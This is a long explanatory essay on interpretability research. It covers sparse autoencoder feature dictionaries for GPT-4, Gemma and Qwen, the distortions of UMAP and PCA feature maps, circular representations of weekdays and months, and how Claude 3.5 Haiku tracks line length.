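OpenAI published a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4 in June 2024. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) replaced the penalty on activations with a simpler rule that keeps a fixed number of the strongest features on each token and sets the rest to zero. The penalty causes activations to be underestimated, and the new rule avoids this. After further changes to the training, only 7 per cent of the features were dead, so the dictionary has about 15 million live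 features, more than Anthropic's 34M dictionary has. When Gao and colleagues put its reconstructions into GPT-4 in place of the real activations, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's computation. The same dictionary scores 98.2 per cent against the zero baseline that Bricken and colleagues used, which shows how much that baseline overstates the quality of the reconstructions.

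Some of the GPT-4 features respond to one concept in several languages, and others to technical subjects such as algebraic rings. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new method shows how GPT-4 thinks in human-understandable concepts* also mentions features for human flaws and price increases. But when the researchers looked at random activations instead of the strongest, many features responded to unrelated things. In the smaller dictionaries they trained on GPT-2, one recurring feature fires on about a fifth of all tokens. Its top examples are full of repetition, such as series of dates or chess moves, but a random sample of its activations usually shows no such repetition.

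### Dictionaries for every layer

The Claude and GPT-4 dictionaries each cover one point in one model. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released dictionaries for all layers of Google's Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They also released transcoders, which predict the output of part of a layer from its input, and models that span several layers, which can help with features that no single layer contains in full. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says that every dictionary for a base model has a version adapted to the chat model, which fills a gap in the Sonnet study. It also says that the team has given lower priority to fundamental research on tools such as SAEs.

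These dictionaries can be much smaller than Anthropic's. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) mainly uses versions with 16,384 features per layer, of which only 10 to 20 fire on a typical token. If the frequency rule from Sonnet holds for Gemma, such a dictionary has separate features mostly for concepts that occur more than once every 16,000 tokens, so most individual bridges probably don't have their own.

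Alibaba's Qwen models now have similar sets of features. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers every layer of seven models, with roughly 32,000 to 128,000 features per layer. In one example, a model slipped into Chinese while answering an English prompt. The researchers ranked the features active on its answer, found one for the Chinese language near the top, and suppressed it. The model then answered entirely in English. In another example, activating a feature for classical Chinese made the model continue a modern story in a classical style. A separate set from Alibaba covers Qwen3 chat models. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) used some of its features to steer these models towards refusing requests.

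Features can also be used to compare collections of text. The Qwen researchers recorded which features fired at the end of each problem in two mathematics tests. Of the features that fired on GSM8K, which contains school-level word problems, 63 per cent also fired on MATH, which contains competition problems. Only 10 per cent of the MATH features fired on GSM8K. MATH therefore activated about six times as many features as GSM8K, although part of that difference may come from MATH having more problems.

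*Qwen-Scope* also tests sensitivity, which was not done for most of the Sonnet features. The researchers took texts in 13 languages that people had labelled toxic or clean. For each language, they used 2,000 texts of each kind to find the features that fire much more often on toxic text. They then classified 1,000 new texts, half of them toxic, counting a text as toxic if any of the chosen features fired anywhere in it. In English, a handful of features from a single layer gave an F1 score above 0.90, so they caught most of the toxic texts and raised few false alarms. As with the detection test, false alarms would make up a much larger share of the flags on ordinary text, where toxicity is rarer.

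The features chosen for different languages overlapped most in the middle layers and between related languages. The middle-layer overlap fits with the bridge feature from the middle of Sonnet, which responds to text in several languages. Features chosen using English text worked well on Russian and French, less well on Arabic and Chinese, and worst on Amharic. They seem to respond partly to toxicity in general and partly to how people express it in particular languages.

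## Gemma and Llama: drawing thousands of features on a two-dimensional map

A map can show a whole dictionary at once, which helps because nobody has time to read thousands of single-feature panels. In October 2025, Hussein and colleagues at Google published an interactive map of 16,384 features from Gemma Scope, a set of dictionaries that Google released for its Gemma 2 models in 2024.

Pointing at a dot shows the feature's machine-written label. The colours come from hierarchical clustering, which joins the most similar features into small groups and then joins those into larger ones. A language model also named the groups, so mistakes in the labels may carry over into the group names.

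Labels of this kind can rest on fairly little text. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) explain in *ConceptViz* that GPT-4o-mini wrote Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope after reading the strongest examples in a sample of 36,864 passages. Each passage has 128 tokens, for a total of about 4.7 million. A feature that fires once in ten million tokens would probably have no examples in the sample.

Many of the features on Google's map concern programming. Hussein and colleagues think this probably reflects the training data. This explanation fits the finding from Claude 3 Sonnet that a dictionary mostly has features for common things. The number of programming features also depends on how finely the autoencoder splits the topic, as it did with "the" in the one-layer model.

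Hussein and colleagues don't say in their post which layer the features come from or which vectors they used to place the dots. The choice of vectors matters because a map can place features by their directions in the model or by the wording of their labels, and closeness means something different in each case.

### How UMAP places the dots

UMAP is the algorithm behind this map and most others like it. It first links every point to its nearest neighbours, then arranges the points on a plane so that linked points end up close together (McInnes, Healy and Melville, 2018).

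Suppose the points are feature directions, and the distance between two of them is 1 minus their cosine. For each feature, UMAP finds the k nearest neighbours and gives each link a weight:

w = e^(−(d − ρ)/σ)

Here d is the distance to that neighbour and ρ is the distance to the nearest one, so the nearest neighbour always gets a weight of 1. UMAP chooses σ separately for every feature, so that its k weights add up to log₂ k. Here are two invented features with k = 4, whose weights must add up to 2:

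| | Nearest | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances from feature A | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Distances from feature B | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Weights, for both features | 1 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.16 |

Feature A has a close neighbour, with a cosine similarity of 0.5. Feature B's nearest neighbour has a cosine similarity of only 0.08. The closest of 16,384 random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream would score about the same, so B may not be meaningfully similar to any other feature. UMAP gives both features exactly the same weights, so its later steps can't distinguish a group of similar features from a set of unrelated ones.

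The link between two features can have a different weight in each direction, a and b, and UMAP combines these into a single weight, a + b − ab. Weights of 0.3 and 0.5, for example, combine to 0.65. If only one of the two features has the other among its neighbours, the missing weight is zero.

In the second stage, UMAP calculates starting positions from the links and then moves the dots many times. Each link pulls its two dots together, more strongly if its weight is high. UMAP also pushes dots away from others that it picks at random. The moves shrink until the map settles. The distance between two features that aren't neighbours affects this stage only indirectly, through chains of links.

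The mapmaker has to choose k. A small k preserves fine detail but tends to break the map into fragments, while a large k shows the broad shape but blurs the detail. When McInnes and colleagues mapped points scattered at random through a cube, a small k produced apparent structure even though the points contained no groups. *Understanding UMAP*, a guide written by Coenen and Pearce at Google, flattens a three-dimensional scan of a woolly mammoth's skeleton. At very low values of k, the map loses almost all of the animal's overall shape.

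The other main setting, the minimum distance, controls how tightly dots can pack together. McInnes and colleagues regard it as essentially a matter of appearance. A clump on a map may therefore be dense only because someone chose a low value.

### Eleven features on a plane

Better settings can't remove the distortion, because a plane has too few dimensions to preserve all the distances between features. Suppose eleven features are all equally unrelated, so every pair is the same distance apart. At most three points on a plane can be arranged like this. If we draw a circle around each of the first two points, with a radius equal to the distance between them, any other point must lie where the circles cross. They cross in two places, which are √3 times as far apart as the first two points, so we can use only one of them. Each further point needs another dimension, so eleven points need ten.

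We can also calculate a minimum for how much the map distorts distances. If the two closest dots are 1 apart and the two farthest are D apart, discs of radius ½ around the eleven dots don't overlap, and their total area is 11π/4. Together the discs form a shape no more than D + 1 across. A circle has the largest area of any shape that wide, π(D + 1)²/4. So (D + 1)² is at least 11, and D is at least 2.3. The farthest pair will look more than twice as far apart as the closest pair, although all the features are equally unrelated.

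For 16,384 dots, the same calculation gives a D of at least 127. Real features are not all equally far apart. But if their directions were random, they would be nearly equally far apart, and the map would still have to show some pairs as over a hundred times closer together than others.

Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, make the same argument about the maps of cells that biologists draw with UMAP from measurements of thousands of genes. They calculate that 10,000 cells need 1,842 dimensions to keep every distance accurate to within 20 per cent. Their formula has to cover every possible data set. Many real data sets would need fewer dimensions, but two will hardly ever be enough.

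UMAP does not always produce a useful map. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) studies SAE features from models trained on gene activity. The features' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.0007, and UMAP plotted them as clouds with no visible structure. The author switched to a layout that links features that fire together.

### A map of Llama

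In 2024, before Google's map, Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* presented a UMAP map of features from a much larger model. An autoencoder trained on chat conversations extracted these features from one layer in the middle of Llama. Goodfire found groups for biomedical knowledge, physics, programming and cognitive biases, and a large group for the sounds and letters of words. Another group, for names, mixed placeholders, citations and name prefixes.

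Some dots sat alone or in small clumps, away from the main mass. Many of these features respond to the special tokens that mark the parts of a chat, or to text that every chat repeats, such as the date at which the model's knowledge ends. Goodfire suggests that because activations on special tokens are often very large, these features' vectors may be unusually long and end up far from the rest. This explanation works only if the map's distances depend on vector length, and cosine similarity does not. Goodfire also suggests that the model and the autoencoder may have memorised text that appeared so often in training, and may represent it differently.

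Goodfire built the map to help its customers find features to steer with. In its demonstration, it asked Llama about the Andromeda Galaxy while turning up a feature for talking like a pirate. At a strength of 0.4, some pirate speech appeared, and at about 0.5 the whole style changed. At 0.6 most of the facts were still right, but the galaxy's size was wrong. At 1.4 every factual claim was wrong, but Claude still gave the answer a high score because it was rating only coherence and pirate style. The labels on the map's dots don't describe such side effects. Goodfire withdrew the demonstration and its programming interface in February 2026, but Neuronpedia still hosts the dictionary.

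### Neighbours, gaps and areas

The safest conclusion to draw from a map is that dots close together probably belong to related features, though even this needs care. In maps of biological cells, Chari and Pachter found that, on average, fewer than half of a cell's 30 nearest neighbours on the map were also among its 30 nearest in the original data. They also trained a program to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant, and this arrangement preserved the distances between cell types about as well as UMAP did.

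Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, repeated the elephant test and got the same result, but thought it measured the wrong thing. Fewer than 40 per cent of a cell's nearest neighbours on their maps were also its nearest neighbours in the original data. But over 90 per cent of the time the neighbours were of the same cell type, and the elephant did far worse on this measure. They recommend using maps to form hypotheses and then testing them in the original data. This seems right for features too, though maps may group features less reliably than cells, which fall into more distinct types.

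Two features are easy to compare by calculating the cosine between their directions. If two neighbouring dots have a cosine near zero, their closeness on the map is an artefact of the layout.

Distances between groups are much less trustworthy. Coenen and Pearce warn that these distances are likely to be meaningless, because UMAP builds its links only from local distances. If the physics group is closer to cooking than to chemistry, that isn't evidence that the model connects physics with cooking. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers still commonly interpret such distances.

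The area of a group is also a poor guide to its range of meanings. As the table of weights shows, UMAP stretches tight groups and shrinks loose ones until they look alike. Counting the dots is a better way to judge how much of Google's map concerns code, but the count describes the dictionary, which can split one concept into several features, and only indirectly describes the model.

The gaps on the map come from the pushing in the second stage, so an empty region doesn't show that the model lacks a concept. A place on the map has no meaning until a dot lands there, and if a concept is missing from the dictionary, the other dots settle without leaving a space for it. Features can also be missing because someone removed them. Goodfire removed about 3.5 per cent of its Llama 3.3 features, some because they were dead and others because they were about harmful subjects such as graphic descriptions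 of crime.

*Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* presents software that shows on the map itself where distances are distorted. This would be useful for feature maps, since readers could see which neighbourhoods to doubt before looking up cosine similarities.

### Starting from a concept

*Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues against drawing every feature at once. The dots overlap, UMAP can place similar features far apart and unrelated ones close together, and many features are too poor in quality to be worth showing.

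Their tool starts from a list of concepts. One list has 1,448 everyday things in 53 categories, such as food and mammals, and another has 1,683 academic topics. For each concept, the tool looks for features whose Neuronpedia labels have a similar meaning. It then shows these features on a UMAP map and in a graph beside it.

An algorithm called ball mapper builds the graph. It chooses some features as centres and puts a ball of the same radius around each, with enough balls to cover every feature. Each ball becomes a node, and a line joins two nodes if their balls share a feature. The tool normally shrinks the balls until none contains more than five features. The balls are in the full space, so features in the same node are close together in that space, wherever the node appears on the screen.

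Yan and colleagues tried this on about 65,000 features from each of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers. One node contained three features, all about music albums. Two of them were each other's nearest neighbours in the full space, but the UMAP view distorted how close they were. Another node, on the border between food and animals, contained features for sugar, honey and bees. When the researchers searched for "fox", they kept finding features for Fox News, and the nearest neighbour was a feature for wolves. The direction for the news channel may still encode something about the animal, which its label leaves out.

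In both the UMAP maps and the graph, features for food and for electronic devices were mixed together in layer 0 and had largely separated by layer 25. On the UMAP maps, the features for everyday things as a whole formed one dense mass in the early layers, two groups in the middle and one again towards the end. The graph instead showed several smaller groups in the middle layers. Yan and colleagues think the model may be forming general concepts, then specialised ones, and finally combining them, but by their own argument the shape of a UMAP map is weak evidence for this.

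Starting from concepts has its own drawback, because researchers find only what they think to look for. They would probably have missed the one-layer model's feature for base64-encoded text. The search also relies on the labels, as Yan and colleagues acknowledge. If a feature has a bad label, the tool will miss it or return it for the wrong concept.

*ConceptViz* also starts from a concept that users type in, and helps them choose a layer and reword vague queries. For example, "interest" could mean money, hobbies or attention. Users can then check a feature's label by entering their own text to see whether the feature fires on it, and by steering the model with the feature.

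In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) return to showing all the features, but in stages. Their tool, Concept Explorer, covers 36,864 features of SmolLM2, a small open model. The top level shows only some of the features, as landmarks. Selecting a landmark opens a more detailed map of the features around it. Large circles mark landmarks that stand for many features. Small circles can lead to rare features, such as one for dashes and list markers that the researchers found among the punctuation features.

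Concept Explorer places features by their descriptions. GPT-5-mini wrote a description of each feature from its 16 strongest examples, another model turned the descriptions into vectors, and a version of UMAP arranged those vectors on the map. Two features with similar descriptions will therefore be neighbours even if the features' own directions are at right angles.

One feature's description covers file types such as "yml", abbreviations, and the words "eyes", "dry" and "nasal", so the feature seems polysemantic. The map can give it only one position, and it ended up in a group called "Programming, glyphs, and emojis". The prompt used to generate the descriptions marked the activating tokens with double angle brackets, and several descriptions treat these brackets as part of the text. One mentions tokens "highlighted with double-angle-bracket markup". Marcílio-Jr and Eler report a small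 cluster that includes such brackets as placeholder markers, and this cluster may be partly a result of the prompt.

Visitors to Neuronpedia can find features without a map. The site holds more than five terabytes of activations, descriptions and other data, and visitors can search it by the meaning of the descriptions or by entering text and seeing which features fire. A feature's page also lists the closest features by cosine similarity. For example, a reader can take a feature in Gemma 2 9B that responds to the word "Map" and see its real neighbours in the same dictionary with one click. The neighbours shown on any UMAP map need to be checked against a list like this.

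### Atoms, brains and galaxies

Features may also form larger patterns that you can't see in a list of neighbours. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) looked for such patterns in Gemma 2 2B at three scales, and measured them in the full space.

The researchers looked for parallelograms at the smallest scale, which they compare to atoms. Man, woman, king and queen would form one if "woman" minus "man" equalled "queen" minus "king". They also looked for trapezoids, in which the two differences point the same way but have different lengths. Austria, Vienna, Switzerland and Bern would form one if a single direction led from countries to their capitals. The researchers calculated the differences between all pairs of features and grouped similar differences together, but found mostly noise.

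They then tried the model's own activations in an early layer, using pairs of words with known relations. The shapes were still poor. The largest source of variation was word length, and "Switzerland" is much longer than the other three words. When they removed such distractions with linear discriminant analysis, the shapes became much clearer. However, this method starts with the correct groups and finds the directions that best separate them, so some improvement was to be expected. The result also concerns activations, so it doesn't show whether the SAE features themselves form such shapes.

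At the middle scale, the researchers asked whether features that fire together also have similar directions, as neurons with related functions often sit together in a brain. They took 16,000 features from layer 12 and ran 50,000 documents through the model. For every block of 256 tokens, they recorded which features fired. They then measured how strongly two features are associated, and the measure that worked best was the phi coefficient:

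φ = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √(A × A′ × B × B′)

Here n₁₁ is the number of blocks in which both features fire, n₀₀ is the number in which neither fires, and n₁₀ and n₀₁ are the numbers in which only one fires. A and A′ are the numbers of blocks with and without the first feature, and B and B′ are the same counts for the second. Suppose each feature fires in 100 blocks out of 1,000. If the features were independent, both would fire in about 10 blocks, and φ would be 0. If both fire in 50 blocks, φ is 0.44.

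The researchers divided the features into groups using only these associations, not the features' directions. With two groups, which they call lobes, one was active on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English lobe split into one for short messages and dialogue and one mainly for scientific papers. Each lobe occupied its own area on a flat map made with t-SNE, an older relative of UMAP. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) gives good reason not to rely on that map alone.

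Li and colleagues therefore tested the lobes in two ways that don't involve the map. They grouped the features a second time, by the cosines between their directions, and measured how well the two groupings matched. They also trained a simple classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its direction, and tested it on features left out of the training. The results were better than chance by 954 and 74 standard deviations respectively.

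Numbers this large rule out coincidence, but they don't measure how strong the connection is, because with thousands of features even a modest connection can be many standard deviations from chance. Part of the connection may also come from how an autoencoder works, since features with similar directions tend to respond to the same activations. The lobes are still much better supported than a coloured region on a UMAP map, because anyone can repeat the test without choosing a layout.

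The largest scale, the galaxy, is the overall shape of the cloud of features. If the features were spread evenly in every direction, the cloud would be round. Li and colleagues measured its variance along its widest direction, its next widest and so on, and found that the variance falls roughly as a power of the direction's rank. Of these three layers, the fall is steepest in layer 12, where the exponent is −0.47, compared with −0.24 in layer 0 and −0.25 in layer 24. The hundredth direction therefore has about 11 per cent of the variance of the first in layer 12, and about 33 per cent in layer 0. They call the shape a "fractal cucumber" and speculate that the middle layers compress information into fewer directions.

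Even this long cloud extends in many directions. If the power law holds exactly for the 100 widest directions in layer 12, the widest two contain only about 8 per cent of the variance across all 100. A map of just those two would leave out the other 92 per cent or so, which helps explain why people use UMAP despite its faults.

Other researchers have clustered the features' directions directly, using an algorithm that can leave features unclustered. In Gemma 2 2B, it left out more than 90 per cent of the features in every layer. Some of the clusters it found were very clear, such as a group of 17 features in GPT-2 that were all for compass directions, with separate features for words such as "northern" and "southern". So a dictionary may contain many small, real groups of related features among a majority that are not closely related to any others, and UMAP draws both on the same map.

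In the simplest version of superposition, features are as far apart as possible, which leaves unexplained why related features have similar directions. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. They trained small networks to compress lists showing which of 10,000 common words occur in a stretch of Wikipedia, and then to rebuild the lists. Words that often occur together got similar directions, because the interference between them can help the network rebuild the lists.

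Suppose "December" and "Christmas" each have a vector whose dot product with itself is 0.6, and the dot product between the two vectors is 0.4. When both words are present, each one's readout is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, which is correct. When only "December" is present, its readout is 0.6 and "Christmas" wrongly gets 0.4, though a threshold can remove some of that error. The arrangement works well if the words usually appear together. It also uses shorter vectors than giving each word its own full-length direction.

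By this account, related words should cluster most when the network has few dimensions or when training penalises large weights, and Prieto and colleagues found both effects. With 200 dimensions, the words formed clear groups, such as verbs, names and sports. With 800, the groups were weaker, but they returned when the researchers added a penalty on large weights, which is common in training language models. The pictures of these groups are also UMAP maps, so their outlines should be read with the same caution as those of other UMAP maps. The networks are far simpler than Gemma, and whether the lobes in layer 12 arise in the same way is still untested.

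## Weekdays and line lengths: concepts stored as circles and curves

The panels and maps so far treat a feature as a single direction, present on a token to some degree or not at all. Days of the week fit this format badly. They repeat in a fixed order, and the distance between two days matters in a sum such as "five days after Thursday". Several language models represent the seven days as points around a circle. Researchers usually draw such shapes with principal component analysis (PCA), a much older and simpler method than UMAP.

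### What PCA keeps and what it discards

PCA takes a set of points, here activation vectors, and subtracts their average. It then finds the direction along which the points vary most, called the first principal component. Each later component is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. A plot usually shows the points' coordinates along two of these components.

A PCA plot is a projection, so it never makes two points look farther apart than they are. A gap on the plot is therefore real, whereas UMAP can create gaps. A circle that lies in the plotted plane keeps its shape. But points that overlap on the plot may be far apart in a direction it leaves out. PCA leaves out directions with little variance, even if the model relies on them. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah warns against assuming that everything after the first few components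 is noise.

Whether a circle is visible also depends on which components are plotted. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences that named a clock time and a weekday. The first component mostly followed the time, and the circle of weekdays appeared in the second and third. A plot of only the first two would have shown the circle edge-on, as a line.

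The order of seven points in a ring can be remarkable, even though the ring itself isn't. Seven points can go round a circle in 360 different orders, counting rotations and mirror images as the same, so a random order would match the calendar one time in 360. For the twelve months, it would match about one time in 20 million.

### Finding the circles

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found such circles without choosing the concepts in advance. They reasoned that a sparse autoencoder will cover a circle with many features, each pointing at a different part of it, and that these features will have similar directions. So they grouped the autoencoder's features by cosine similarity, rebuilt the model's activations from one group at a time, and ran PCA on each reconstruction.

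In the smallest GPT-2, one group of features showed the days of the week in order around a circle, another the months, and a third the years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months. The circles were usually clearest in the second and third components. The first component was a kind of intensity that changed the circle's radius, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

The researchers had picked these groups by eye, and they wanted a test for whether a two-dimensional feature is really two ordinary features side by side. They call a feature reducible if, after some rotation, it splits in either of two ways:

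- Its parts are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be.
- Its parts are never active together, as with a separate direction for each breed of dog.

A circle doesn't split into independent parts, because knowing one coordinate of a point on it leaves at most two possible values for the other, however you rotate the axes. The test for parts that are never active together searches for a straight line that passes close to as many points as possible, since one part would be zero along that line. A line can meet a circle at most twice, so it can pass through no more than two of the seven days.

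Real activations meet these conditions only roughly, so Engels and colleagues scored how closely each group met them. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2, the weekdays ranked 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. The researchers couldn't say why they had found so few other groups that made sense. They may have failed to recognise some, or there may not be many.

### Thursday plus five days

On a circle, adding days is a rotation. Put Monday at 0 degrees and move 360/7, or about 51.4, degrees for each day. Thursday is then at 154.3 degrees, with coordinates x = −0.90 and y = 0.43. Five days are a turn of θ = 257.1 degrees, whose cosine is −0.22 and whose sine is −0.97:

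new x = x cos θ − y sin θ = 0.20 + 0.42 = 0.62

new y = x sin θ + y cos θ = 0.87 − 0.09 = 0.78

Tuesday is at 51.4 degrees. Because 411.4 degrees is the same angle, counting past the end of the week needs no separate step.

To see whether models use their circles for such sums, Engels and colleagues wrote 49 prompts about weekdays and 144 about months. GPT-2 has the circles but answered only 8 weekday and 10 month prompts correctly, about as many as guessing would give, so a circle in a PCA plot doesn't show that a model can calculate with it. Mistral 7B got 31 and 125 right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143.

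In Mistral and Llama, the researchers then moved the activation at the starting day's token to another day's place on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the prompts. In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation vector from a prompt about that other day. In Mistral, they also tried points inside and outside the circle, and the point's angle largely determined which day the model favoured.

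The experiment shows that these models can read the starting day from the circle, but not that they rotate it to get the answer. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that when Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative, is asked for the month six months after August, it instead adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February.

Their main evidence comes from copying part of an activation from one prompt to another. At layer 18, they took the part that carries the answer to a question about months and put it into an ordinary addition prompt. In over 60 per cent of cases the model then wrote the sum, such as 14, or, oddly, the sum plus 100. It never wrote a month. Two questions with the same answer, September, gave different numbers if one sum was 9 and the other 21. That difference would have been lost if the model had already converted the sums to positions on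 the calendar circle. For some questions that Llama got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the copied activation still often produced the correct sum, 30, which shows that the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

Llama adds using circles that represent ordinary numbers and have periods such as 2, 5 and 10. Feucht and colleagues traced this addition to 28 neurons, which fall into groups by period and are used for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. The PCA plot of the calendar circle was accurate, but the obvious inference, that the model adds by moving around that circle, was wrong.

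### How Haiku counts characters

Unlike the name of a weekday, which is usually one token, the number of characters in a line isn't given in the input, because tokens don't come labelled with their lengths. Emails, court rulings and source code often break their lines at a fixed width, so a model that predicts such text has to predict the breaks. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*.

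In the researchers' main example, each line has room for 50 characters and the current one has reached 42. The next word would be "aluminum", which takes ten characters with its space and full stop, but only eight are left, so Haiku predicts a line break. To do this it needs the current count, the width of the earlier lines, the difference between the two, and the length of a word it hasn't written. The researchers also wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line Haiku was placing the breaks correctly with high probability.

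They averaged the residual stream after the second layer for each count from 1 to 150 and ran PCA on the 150 averages. Six components held 95 per cent of the variance. Within them the counts form a single twisting curve, which looks like a helix in the first three. A linear readout also explains 98.5 per cent of the variance in the count, so someone who ran only that test could have concluded that Haiku stores the count along one direction.

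Storing the counts along a single direction would work badly. Neighbouring counts have to be far enough apart to be distinguished despite noise, so the vector for 150 would have to be much longer than the vector for 1. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. A curve that bends through six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts distinct while all the vectors stay about the same length.

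A curve also makes it easy to compare two counts. The token for a line break carries the width of the line it ends, on a similar curve. Certain attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, rotate one curve against the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. In a simplified version, the count i sits on a circle at 2i degrees and the width k at 2k degrees. If a head rotates the counts by 10 degrees, the dot product of the two is

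cos(2(k − i) − 10)

The dot product is largest when k − i = 5, so the head responds most when five characters are left, whatever the line width. If both numbers lay along a single direction, the dot product would be proportional to i × k, which only grows and has no peak near the end of the line.

The peak on one circle is blunt, so the result is still 0.98 with ten characters left. If we add a second circle that turns ten times as fast and average the two results, the value at ten characters left drops to 0.41. But the fast circle repeats every 18 characters, so the average is back up to 0.90 with 23 left. Haiku's curve has similar but fainter repeat peaks, which Gurnee and colleagues call ringing. They result from representing a sharp measurement in few dimensions. Haiku also combines several heads with different offsets. One head gives similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters left,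 but the sum of the heads differs between these two cases.

Gurnee and colleagues tested this account by interfering with the model:

- They deleted the six dimensions that hold the curve. Haiku's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break.
- In the "aluminum" example, they subtracted the average vector for the true count and added the one for a different count. Changing only the six dimensions was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line.
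- They inserted the characters "@@", which mark positions in listings of changes to code. Some of the counting heads normally attend to the previous line break, and now they attended to "@@" as well, which disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and most of the disruptive ones were related to code.

The "@@" experiment is especially convincing, because the researchers found the weakness by studying the heads and then used it to cause an error.

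### Ten panels for one curve

The researchers had started with features before turning to the curve. Their dictionary has 10 million features, learned by a relative of the sparse autoencoder, and ten of these follow the character count. Each is active over one stretch of the line, such as roughly characters 35 to 55 for one and 45 to 65 for another, and the stretches get longer as the count rises. At most counts two features are active, and their relative strengths show where the count lies between them. Together the ten features reproduce the curve closely, with slight kinks.

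The usual display splits this one curve into ten separate panels, one for each feature. The highlighted words on each panel share only their position in the line, and no panel shows that its feature has neighbours on the curve. Gurnee and colleagues recall looking through dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to line breaks without seeing how they differed. They saw the differences only when they ran the features on synthetic text and plotted each one's average activation against the count, which produced a row of overlapping hills. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* describes similar hills in open models and reports that machine-written labels often miss the features' role in counting.

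Plotting the hills requires knowing what quantity to put on the axis. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, look for a method that doesn't require this. An autoencoder could cover a curve with a small fixed group of features that all fire everywhere on it, in changing proportions, or it could tile the curve, with each feature firing on its own stretch. The researchers found that real autoencoders mix the two untidily, with many redundant features. Their method searches for groups of features that fire together more or less often than chance would explain. Engels and colleagues relied on features having similar directions, which isn't always enough to find such a group.

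Tiling may also explain some of the trouble with steering. Turning up one feature pushes the activation straight towards a single spot, which takes it off the curve. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that tiling also explains why retrained autoencoders find different features, since the same curve can be divided in many ways. Haiku's character counts seem to be an exception, because dictionaries of different sizes divided them into nearly the same stretches, apart from some feature splitting by line width.

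### Circles that come from the text

A model might arrange the months in a circle simply because of how people write. In the Wikipedia text that Prieto and colleagues used for their small networks, January appears more often with December and February than with August. When they ran PCA on the raw records of which months appear together, without using a network, the months already formed a circle. Their narrower networks reproduced this circle, while wider ones stored the months in perpendicular directions instead.

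Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, turned this into a theory. They assume that how often two months appear together, allowing for how common each one is, depends only on the time between them. For simple models of word meaning, they prove that each month's coordinates must then be waves:

a₁ cos t, a₁ sin t, a₂ cos 2t, a₂ sin 2t, …

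Here t is the month's position in the year, expressed as an angle. The slowest waves are the largest, so PCA finds them first, and they form a circle. The faster waves add ripples. The predicted shapes closely match those in large language models. The circle remained even when the researchers deleted every sentence that mentioned two months, because many other words also vary with the season.

Similar directions for neighbouring months or days cause little interference if the features rarely fire on the same token, as with the three colours in a plane. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, measure this interference by multiplying the cosine between two features by how often both fire and how strongly.

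Other shapes exist because the model needs them for a calculation. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to say in which direction one American city lies from another. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so the network could not copy patterns of co-occurrence, but it still learned the cities' coordinates, in effect a map. Two tests showed that the network used this map, which a plot alone could not have shown. When the researchers kept only the internal directions that encoded the coordinates, accuracy fell from 98 to 93 per cent. When they removed those directions and kept the rest, it fell to 22 per cent.

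### Regions, rays and the space between days

If concepts can be curved, the basic unit of a display could be a region instead of a direction. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divided the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B into as many as 32,000 regions. They describe each activation as

x ≈ μ + Wz

where μ is the centre of its region, the columns of W are ten directions in which activations in that region tend to vary, and z says how far x lies along each. When x is near a border, the method blends several regions.

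Some regions are narrow, such as one for the word "National", where directions within the region separate the contexts in which the word appears. Others are broad, such as one for films, where directions separate genres. Emotions take up several neighbouring regions. Moving an activation towards the centre of a region usually steered the models better than turning up an SAE feature. This fits the idea that pushing an activation along a single direction tends to move it outside the area where real activations lie, but it doesn't show that the model itself divides things into these regions.

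Olah defends the linear hypothesis in the same Anthropic update. He argues that its important claims are that features combine by addition and that making a feature stronger just scales its vector, not that features are one-dimensional. A circle can satisfy both conditions. Each point on it defines a ray from the origin, and that ray works like an ordinary feature with a fixed meaning. A curve is therefore a continuous family of directions, and a probe for "Tuesday" still finds a direction. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in this sense.

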